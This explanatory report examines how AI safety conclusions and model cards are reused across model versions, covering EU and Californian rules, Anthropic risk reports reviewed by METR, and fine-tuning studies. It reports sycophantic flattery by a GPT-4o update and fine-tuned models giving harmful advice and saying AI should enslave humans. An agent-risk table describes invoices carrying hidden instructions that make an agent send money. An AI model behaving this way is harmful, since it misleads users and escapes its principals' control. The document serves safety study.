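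Yu and colleagues first listed SimLingo's tasks and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each situation. They then wrote two reusable patterns for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The hazard analysis therefore shaped the template, whereas the chatbot's developer in the earlier example had to fit its hazards into an existing template. The patterns do not yet cover ambiguous instructions or deliberate attempts to mislead the car.

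SimLingo drives only in a simulator. Yu and colleagues included the goal of accepting safe instructions in its safety argument partly because the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points. That reason would not apply on a real road. The goal might still be appropriate, since a car that ignored a passenger's instruction to stop could be dangerous, but engineers would have to justify it again.

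These trials show that researchers can apply templates to AI systems, including one built on a widely used model. But neither trial compared the hazards that teams found with and without a template, and there appears to be no published test of the cyber template on a real deployment.

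## What happens when safety conclusions are carried from one AI model to the next?

AI developers release and update models too often to repeat every safety test, so they apply some conclusions about one model to the next. This is reasonable for claims about what a less capable model cannot do, but riskier for claims about how a model behaves, because a small change in training can alter behaviour that the old tests never covered. European rules permit such reuse under stated conditions, while Californian law leaves much of the decision to developers' own policies.

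### When the EU accepts a comparison

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that it is complying. The code's safety and security chapter sets out what companies agree to do, and the European Commission says it applies to only a small number of them.

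Developers carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. They can skip more of the assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They make this comparison separately for each major risk, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model.

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

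- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has passed the full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- The developer has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
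- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other good reason, that would lead it to expect a materially higher risk.

A developer that meets all six can save a good deal of work:

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
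|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | The developer can skip this for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The developer can skip this for the risk in question |
| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | The developer can skip this if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where safety requires it | The developer can skip this |

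The developer still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It also has to look for new risks before comparing the models, an important safeguard that Hawkins and Kelly's software template lacked.

The condition about differences is weaker because it covers only differences the developer knows about. A developer that has hardly studied the new model's behaviour will know of few differences, so it can meet the condition more easily than one that has studied that behaviour closely.

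A developer can also use a model from before July 2025 as the reference, even if that model never went through the full assessment. Some older surgical meshes had a similar advantage in the United States. Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the exemptions to skip parts of it apparently cannot serve as a reference. This should prevent the long chains of comparisons found among the meshes.

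If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, even if the reference model lost its status because someone found it dangerous.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause using the example of a company that trains three related models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it has a good basis for comparing the two. METR (2025), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a template for EU safety frameworks that includes a section on similarly safe or safer models, so companies do not have to write this part of their policy from scratch. METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent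 its view of an ideal framework.

The Code is stricter about changes to a model that is already on the market. A developer must update its report if it has good reason to think a change has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a new use, and a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed model.

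This rule could have caught the hazard in the earlier example of a chatbot that gained a network scanner, because access to a new tool can be a reason to reassess. The developer must also state in its first report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument, much as Šljivo and colleagues' contracts do for vehicle parts.

### California's law and company policies

According to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

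Developers must review this framework at least once a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for changing it. The law does not define the term.

Californians therefore get a new document with each major release, but the developer's own framework largely determines how much new testing supports it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, updates that are unexpectedly more capable, and new features that make the earlier findings inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for an assessment when the company first releases a model, and another for later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

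Under both policies, the main trigger for a new assessment is greater capability, so an update that makes a model behave worse without making it more capable might not lead to one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card for each major release. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report on its models as a group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). For models released between two reports, Anthropic therefore has to reuse some conclusions from the earlier one.

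### Three documents that rely on earlier models

In its first report of this kind, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this conclusion "applies to future models within a specified scope of applicability".

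Anthropic was therefore reusing its conclusion before the next model existed. A written scope makes this less risky, because the next team can check whether the new model falls within it. But the team has to test the model to do that, and the scope may leave out a difference that matters.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low for "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". If Opus 4.6 cannot do this work, a weaker model should not be able to either, so retesting every older model would add little. This reasoning does not apply to stronger models, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the conclusion did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview.

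A safety conclusion carried over from the strongest model to weaker ones is no better supported for them than for the strongest. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

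METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

The February argument also left out a hazard. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before then, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. Retesting Opus 4.6 for full automation would not have revealed this omission.

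The third example is the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026. It includes a preliminary assessment by METR (2026) of how well the model could do AI research. METR based the assessment partly on "Background information about trends, and capabilities of previous models" and partly on new information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

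METR then ran a few of its own tests. In one, the model carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a third tested conceptual reasoning. METR had access for ten business days. The EU Code suggests at least 20 for most tests of this kind, but does not apply that figure to a preliminary outside assessment.

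METR's reuse of the older models' results in the Mythos 5.1 assessment seems sensible. METR used them as background and combined them with new evidence, so readers do not have to assume the models are alike. A more serious limitation is that most of the new evidence came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary.

### The August 2026 risk report

In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called almost all of Anthropic's 186-page second risk report of 2026 "meaningfully new". This is one reader's impression, but regular readers should notice when a report is mostly copied from the previous one, so it suggests that this one was not.

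Several conclusions had changed since February. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum and the tests could no longer measure how much a new model had improved.

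Anthropic also disclosed a gap in a classifier meant to filter out dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The gap went unnoticed for 11 months. The report covered only February to July, so the gap must have begun before the previous report came out.

Any conclusion about any model that relied on the filter while the gap lasted was too favourable. Anthropic changed its earlier rating to a worse one. But the disclosure does not show that Anthropic had reused an old claim without testing the filter, since a new test can also miss a gap.

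The dispute about the report's section on automated research concerned a different problem. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

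METR had seen a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

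This was a flaw in how Anthropic described new and uncertain evidence, not simply a reused conclusion, so better rules on reuse would not have prevented it. An outside reviewer with access to the underlying figures could find the flaw.

Most reviewers have less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find faults in its reasoning, but they would find it much harder to discover a hazard or test result that the developer left out. The organisations that approved the Boeing 787's battery had the same difficulty.

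METR's reviewers had more access, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, especially when the hazard is AI progress that is too fast, but the redactions leave outsiders less able to judge whether the conclusion would also apply to the next model.

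### How quickly a conclusion goes out of date

METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, a six-month-old risk report is now about as out of date as a year-old one was in the earlier period.

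The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the speed-up at about 1.7. Including recent models that Anthropic used only internally raised the estimate to about 1.9. SiliconANGLE reported that the August risk report had already revealed one unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A conclusion based only on public models can therefore be out of date when it is published.

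### The update that passed its usual checks

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

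OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. It reviewed new versions through automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, conversations between expert testers and the model, and safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with it. A small number of ordinary users then tried the update in a comparison known as an A/B test. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

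None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

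The good A/B result should not have reassured anyone about sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. Suppose one update in ten is too sycophantic, and users prefer 90% of the sycophantic updates to the old version but only 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, 90 sycophantic ones and 540 others would pass the test. An update that passes would therefore have about a 14% chance of being too sycophantic (90 ÷ 630), up from 10% before the test.

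Training may have gone wrong in a similar way. OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As with the reusable modules in Lee and colleagues' framework, checking each part separately could not show that the combination was safe.

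People had also changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that many more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery that may be harmless in an answer about a holiday plan could be dangerous when someone is thinking about stopping their medication. The hazard therefore came partly from the new model and partly from a new use, and OpenAI's release checks did not yet adequately cover either.

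This is the best evidence in these cases that an AI model with a new problem can pass a familiar set of checks. The account comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its mistakes as understandable, but it includes details that are unflattering to the company. It shows that OpenAI reused a procedure that included no check for the hazard, but not that the company copied an old safety argument.

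OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These trials could reveal hazards that no test covers yet, whereas the sycophancy tests mainly guard against repeating the same mistake.

### Why developers do not repeat every test

Spending the EU Code's 20 business days on each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have taken OpenAI 100 working days in less than a year. Teams can work in parallel, but the Code expects each team to know the particular risk it is testing, and there are few qualified outside evaluators. METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment without pay. Samwald and colleagues note that giving evaluators deeper access to a model can also create security risks.

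Repeating a test on a stronger model would reveal very little if the earlier model already got nearly every question right, because the stronger one will probably do so too. The time would be better spent on a harder test, or on looking for hazards that existing tests do not cover.

Developers have the strongest case for reusing a finding about what a model can do when the new model is weaker at the relevant task. A small model with extra training in biology could do worse than a larger one on most benchmarks and still be better at helping someone make a weapon. Findings about safeguards and behaviour need more retesting, because a weaker model can have a faulty filter or flatter its users just as easily as a stronger one.

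As a compromise, the EU Code has developers run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training or when a model gets a new tool. If the results are worrying, they test more thoroughly. This is a sensible way to watch for known problems, but OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably have passed light tests too, unless one of them measured sycophancy. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in the full assessment, but the lighter tests can be entirely automated.

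## What do studies of model cards show about copied text?

Large studies show that many model cards contain little about safety and many developers rely on templates or automatically generated text. Separate experiments show that further training can make a model less safe, so a card copied from the original model can be wrong about the new model. But nobody has shown that a copied card caused harm.

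### How a card passes from one model to another

Companies that write system cards for their major releases can at least test their own models again. Many developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. People often adapt these models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. They can then publish the result on Hugging Face, a website that hosted about 2.3 million models in December 2025. The text on a model's page is called its model card.

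*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that cards for derivative models, such as fine-tuned ones, "often extend the base model's card". The researchers wanted original text, so they excluded all such cards from their sample. They did not measure how much text the cards shared.

Some copied text stays true after fine-tuning. The model's basic design usually doesn't change, and the description of the original training data is still accurate, though no longer complete. Safety test results are less likely to remain valid, because fine-tuning changes the behaviour that the tests measured.

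Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 100 harmful requests, and it refuses 95. An online pharmacy fine-tunes the chatbot on its customer emails and copies the developer's model card, including this result. If the pharmacy's version refuses only 80 of the same requests, it answers 20 of them, four times as many as the copied card implies.

Copying a warning is usually safer than copying a reassurance. One card author wrote that a model might have the same biases as BERT, the older language model it came from. If the new training removed those biases, the warning would make readers a little too careful. A copied claim that a model refuses harmful requests could make readers careless if it were no longer true.

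### Which sections authors leave out

Model cards are public, so researchers can analyse them in bulk, as they have with company reports. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Readers were therefore much more likely to learn how a model was trained than how well it worked or where it might fail. The gap was also growing, because training sections were becoming more common and most others less common.

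Three newer studies looked for safety information in different ways. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related terms. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword check of 18 popular cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool that extracts information from a model's page and sorts it into standard fields.

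| Study | Models | Information found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 top cards | Limitations section | 39.0% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Any safety-specific field | 75.2% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular | Section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
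| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |

The higher figures come from popular models and broader definitions, so we can't use the table to judge whether cards have improved since 2022. Erfan and colleagues' tool probably missed some information that a person would have found, so their figures may also be too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet *Learning From the Best* describes a card for the image generator Stable Diffusion that has a section on intended use.

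Chae and colleagues found that model card authors often wrote general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested the model or what had gone wrong. Such warnings are as easy to copy as RoSPA's "use appropriate equipment".

### Cards get shorter from parent to child

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and about 1.25 million model cards for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. When a model's owner had recorded which earlier model it came from, they compared the two as parent and child. These links formed family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep.

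On average, the parent model's card was about twice as long as the child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters, so wholesale copying can't be the usual pattern. About 30% of derivative models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves), but not on those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues think fine-tuning software writes this text.

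They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Shared software could explain part of this. If the same program writes the cards for a legal assistant and a medical one, the cards may look very similar even though the models have different hazards.

A short card that links to the parent's card and describes only what changed could be more useful than a long copy. Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length and wording but did not check their accuracy. They also warn that changes to Hugging Face's forms affect what developers report.

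Text produced by software can also contain new facts. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, using identical template wording. They welcomed this because the tools track carbon emissions from training, which few developers would otherwise report.

Other automatic text may be template text that nobody filled in. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted the words in 1,576,152 cards. The two most common were "information" and "needed", and "optional" came fourth. Most likely, many card writers left prompts such as "more information needed" in place, although Bajcsy and Keyrouz do not say so. Their counts may contain errors, because they list "available" and "base" among words that never appear in any card, which is hard to believe.

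Another 753,881 models had no card. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models, each card took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, writing the missing cards would take about half a million hours, so it is understandable that people use templates.

### Information that disappears along the way

To check a derivative model's card against the original, readers need to know which model it was derived from. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which developers often train a model partly on text or ratings produced by other models but rarely disclose this in a standard way. Readers then cannot tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from its own developer or from another system.

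Uncertainty about a licence can disappear as people pass information on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces licences from datasets to models and then to applications. In 91,067 of 232,270 such chains (about 39%), the licence was unknown at an earlier stage but had a definite label at a later one. Someone who saw only the last label would have no reason to suspect a gap. This is a legal problem, but a safety claim could become more definite in the same way if each new author copied it and left out the doubts.

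### How further training changes a model's safety

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) examined Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets could weaken this safety training even when nobody intended it, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

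Researchers have since found the same tendency in other models. *SafeTune* (2026) reports lower refusal rates in models its researchers fine-tuned, but cautions that the pattern may change with longer training or a different method.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had published, which is closer to the situation of someone reading an inherited card. They compared eight versions from one family of small Llama models with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on average in tests of whether they would help with harmful requests.

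That average makes ordinary fine-tuning look somewhat worse than it was. The largest drop among the eight was in Meta's model from before instruction training, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. Six of the other seven were less safe than the original and one was safer. Han and Takahashi had also deliberately included some unsafe models. In a second family, based on Alibaba's Qwen, they found no average drop in safety.

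A medical model's safety is hard to predict from its purpose. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from extra medical training. Three of the medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. A copied card would have overstated the safety of the first three and understated UltraMedical's.

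The size of any change also depends on how researchers measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the test questions and with the person or program judging the answers. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing under different settings. Good evidence shows that fine-tuning can reduce safety, but it doesn't provide a standard number of points to subtract from the parent model's score.

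### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause problems unrelated to that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained code with a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code most of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to harmless questions about other subjects. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. It also asserted that AI should enslave humans.

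On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model. The researchers chose the questions, so these figures do not measure how often the models would misbehave in everyday use.

Models trained in a similar way on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. Betley and colleagues suspect that the models responded to the apparent intention behind the answers, but do not fully understand why it happens.

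Other researchers have produced similar effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

This makes a copied safety result harder to check than the pharmacy example suggests. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. If the pharmacy had repeated the original 100 requests on such a model, the model might have refused 95 again. The card's refusal figure would be correct for the new model, but a customer could still get dangerous advice after asking an innocent question.

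Few developers would deliberately train a model only on insecure code. A company might do something similar by accident if it trained one on its own old software, but that software would also contain plenty of sound code, and the main experiment did not test such a mixture.

### From a wrong card to actual harm

A copied card causes harm only if it makes a claim that is false for the new model and somebody relies on that claim. The fine-tuning experiments show that copied claims can become false, but they do not show how often this happens on Hugging Face, because the researchers did not compare the models' test results with their cards' claims.

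Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to cards. After Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to the 42 models, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that did not get one. But this does not show that people read the safety sections, or that they would have chosen a different model if those sections had been more accurate.

Most poor model cards probably reach very few people. Only about 3% of the 2.9 million models that Erfan and colleagues began with had more than 100 downloads. A false safety claim on one widely used model could matter more than thousands of empty cards on rarely used models.

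## How can one check that a reused argument fits its new setting?

A reviewer can check a reused safety argument in six steps. Nobody appears to have tested all six together, but each has some support from accidents, trials or experiments.

1. List what the old argument assumes about the system, its users and its surroundings.
2. List everything that has changed since engineers wrote it.
3. Have people who have not seen the old hazard list search for hazards in the new setting.
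4. Ask the people who run or maintain the system what goes wrong.
5. Compare the old and new texts to see what the authors altered.
6. Ask somebody to argue that the system is unsafe.

The people who search for hazards should not also list the old argument's assumptions, because reading that argument would show them the old hazards. A reviewer working alone can search for hazards and write down the results before reading the old argument.

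### Assumptions and changes

The Ariane 5 failure is the best evidence for listing the old argument's assumptions and the new setting's conditions, then comparing the two lists. Assumption-guarantee contracts make this easy because they state the assumptions explicitly, but most old arguments don't have them, so the reviewer has to find the assumptions in the text.

Checking that a reused argument fits its new setting can take a long time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It also cites Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may end up checking mainly how it is presented.

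It is quicker to start from the list of changes and look for the assumptions that each one affects. The reviewer still has to look widely because, as Viger (2025) points out in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a small, local change to a system can affect distant parts of its safety case. For example, giving a chatbot a password may take one line of code, but it affects claims about privacy, misuse and how to shut the system down.

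### Searching before reading the old list

The fault-tree experiments are the main reason to search for hazards before reading the old list, although they did not test whether people find more hazards when they start without a list. The searchers will miss some hazards that the old list includes, so they should read it afterwards and add those.

A thorough search probably takes more work than any other step. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, analyzing a service's reliability with a structured method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They found defects that would probably have led Google to prevent at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start. If the engineers worked half-time, the study took five person-months. That is a small effort compared with four major incidents, but too slow to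 repeat for every update to an AI model. Mylius suggests starting with the worst possible losses, which would make a shorter search more useful.

### Asking the people who run the system

*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which clinical teams at nine British hospital sites, most of them in England, wrote safety cases for their own work. One team, for example, examined prescribing for patients who moved from the emergency department to an admissions unit. The researchers did 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced. A fourteenth was due, but the site responsible for it struggled with the programme and never wrote it.

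The safety cases listed between five and 99 hazards, with a median of 22. Some of these hazards had been unknown to people who had worked at the hospital for years. One participant said that "there's still things you didn't realise actually went on".

The teams could fix some hazards themselves, such as poor communication or confusion about who was responsible for a task, but not others, such as short staffing. Hospital leaders often couldn't fix these either, because the solution depended on money or on other organisations. None of the 13 safety cases made a clear, strongly argued claim that the service was safe. One team told its hospital's board that its safety case showed the service was unsafe.

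Some leaders welcomed this information. Others worried that a safety case would divert money from a hazard that had already hurt people to one that had not. One leader compared the usual approach to a council that waits for a death before it pays for a road crossing.

An observer at one meeting noted that staff did not write down some improvements because they knew they could not make them. If staff leave out a hazard for the same reason, a team that later copies the document will not learn about it, even if that team could easily fix it. A reviewer should ask staff to report hazards whether or not they can do anything about them, and then pass the list to someone with the authority to act.

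The study is good evidence that staff know about hazards that others have missed, but Liberati and colleagues could not establish that patients became safer. The teams also wrote their safety cases from scratch, so we can't tell from the study how many hazards a copied one would have left out. The work was slow and difficult for clinicians, who had to learn new methods while doing their usual jobs. A reviewer who only interviews staff would need much less time and effort, but might learn less.

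### Comparing the texts

Comparing the text of two documents is the quickest step, because software can do it in minutes. Researchers have shown that this works on company reports, where changes in the text often meant that something had gone wrong. At Grenfell Tower, a comparison would have shown that three assessments contained the same passage about pigeon netting.

Comparing the new safety argument with the old one is most useful alongside a list of what has changed in the setting. If a clinic has replaced all its infusion pumps but the section on pumps is identical to last year's, the reviewer should read that section first. The text might still be correct, but someone who knows the pumps has to check.

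### Arguing the opposite case

Haddon-Cave complained that people writing military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe, and so tended to reach the conclusion they had started with. He also repeated Kelly's warning that a safety case needs both a writer and someone to challenge its assumptions, and that organisations too often lack the challenger.

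He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also proposed that a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED). "Home-grown" meant that the armed forces should write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

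These principles would make boilerplate harder to hide, since useless paragraphs are easier to notice in a short document. But none of them requires anyone to check that an argument fits a new setting, so a squadron could write a succinct, home-grown risk case by copying its own previous one.

The official record, in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, shows that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) rejected only the name "risk case", although Feakins and colleagues write that it reviewed and rejected risk cases themselves. The MOD thought a new name would add confusion and that it could achieve the same purpose without one. It accepted Haddon-Cave's other five recommendations on risk cases, some only in principle. For example, manufacturers would still write the first safety case for a new design. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave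 welcomed the acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations overall.

It is less clear how much changed in practice. In 2012 the audit panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter. MOD guidance still uses the term "safety case".

AI safety researchers have since used the term "risk case" with a different meaning. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues correctly object that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case. But a second document that argues against release is a sensible idea whatever its name. Its main cost is that the developer or regulator has to pay a second team that understands the system well enough to criticise it.

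### From chat assistant to agent

NASA defines an agentic system as AI that "plans, uses tools, and takes actions autonomously within defined authority". Suppose a company has accepted a model as a chat assistant that answers questions from its accounts staff. It now wants the same model to pay suppliers' invoices as an agent, with a login for the accounting system and access to the internet. A reviewer might set out the old assumptions like this:

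| Old assumption | Does it still hold? | New evidence needed | Hazard specific to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads each answer before acting on it | No | Trials of whole tasks in a copy of the accounting system | The agent pays the wrong supplier before anyone notices |
| Only staff give the model instructions | No | Tests with instructions hidden in invoices and web pages | A stranger's invoice contains text that makes the agent send money |
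| The model cannot use any accounts | No | A list of everything the login permits, and tests of whether the agent stays within its task | The agent changes payroll records while trying to correct an invoice |
| Refusing harmful requests prevents most misuse | Only partly | Tests of harmful tasks split into ordinary-looking steps | An employee has the agent commit fraud through a series of routine payments |
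| Closing the chat stops any harm | No | Tests of stopping the agent halfway and reversing its actions | The agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording it, so somebody pays it again |
| The model reads English and French accurately | Yes, if the model is unchanged | Confirmation that it is the same version | None |

The company can keep its old language tests, but it needs new evidence for the other five assumptions. One trial in a copy of the accounting system, with no real money, could provide much of that evidence.

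The old error rate also applies only to a single answer, while the agent's task takes many steps. Suppose the chat assistant gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, and staff caught most of the mistakes. If the agent takes 20 steps to pay an invoice and has a 1% chance of an error at each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. A manager who applied the old 1% figure to the whole invoice would greatly underestimate the chance of an error.

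The table is also incomplete because it starts from the old assumptions. The accounts staff might add that criminals often email them pretending to be a supplier with a new bank account. Experienced staff call the supplier to check, but nobody wrote this down because the chat assistant never paid anyone. An agent that follows only the written procedure would skip the call.

### Language models that write safety arguments

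Language models can now help write and review safety cases, which makes arguments easier to both copy and check. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) found 14 works on the subject. Seven were about generating arguments and six about generating possible objections to them.

Odu (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in safety case templates for several systems, including an underwater robot. The results followed the templates, but the models sometimes got the relationships between parts wrong and did less well than human experts. Odu recommended that people and models share the work.

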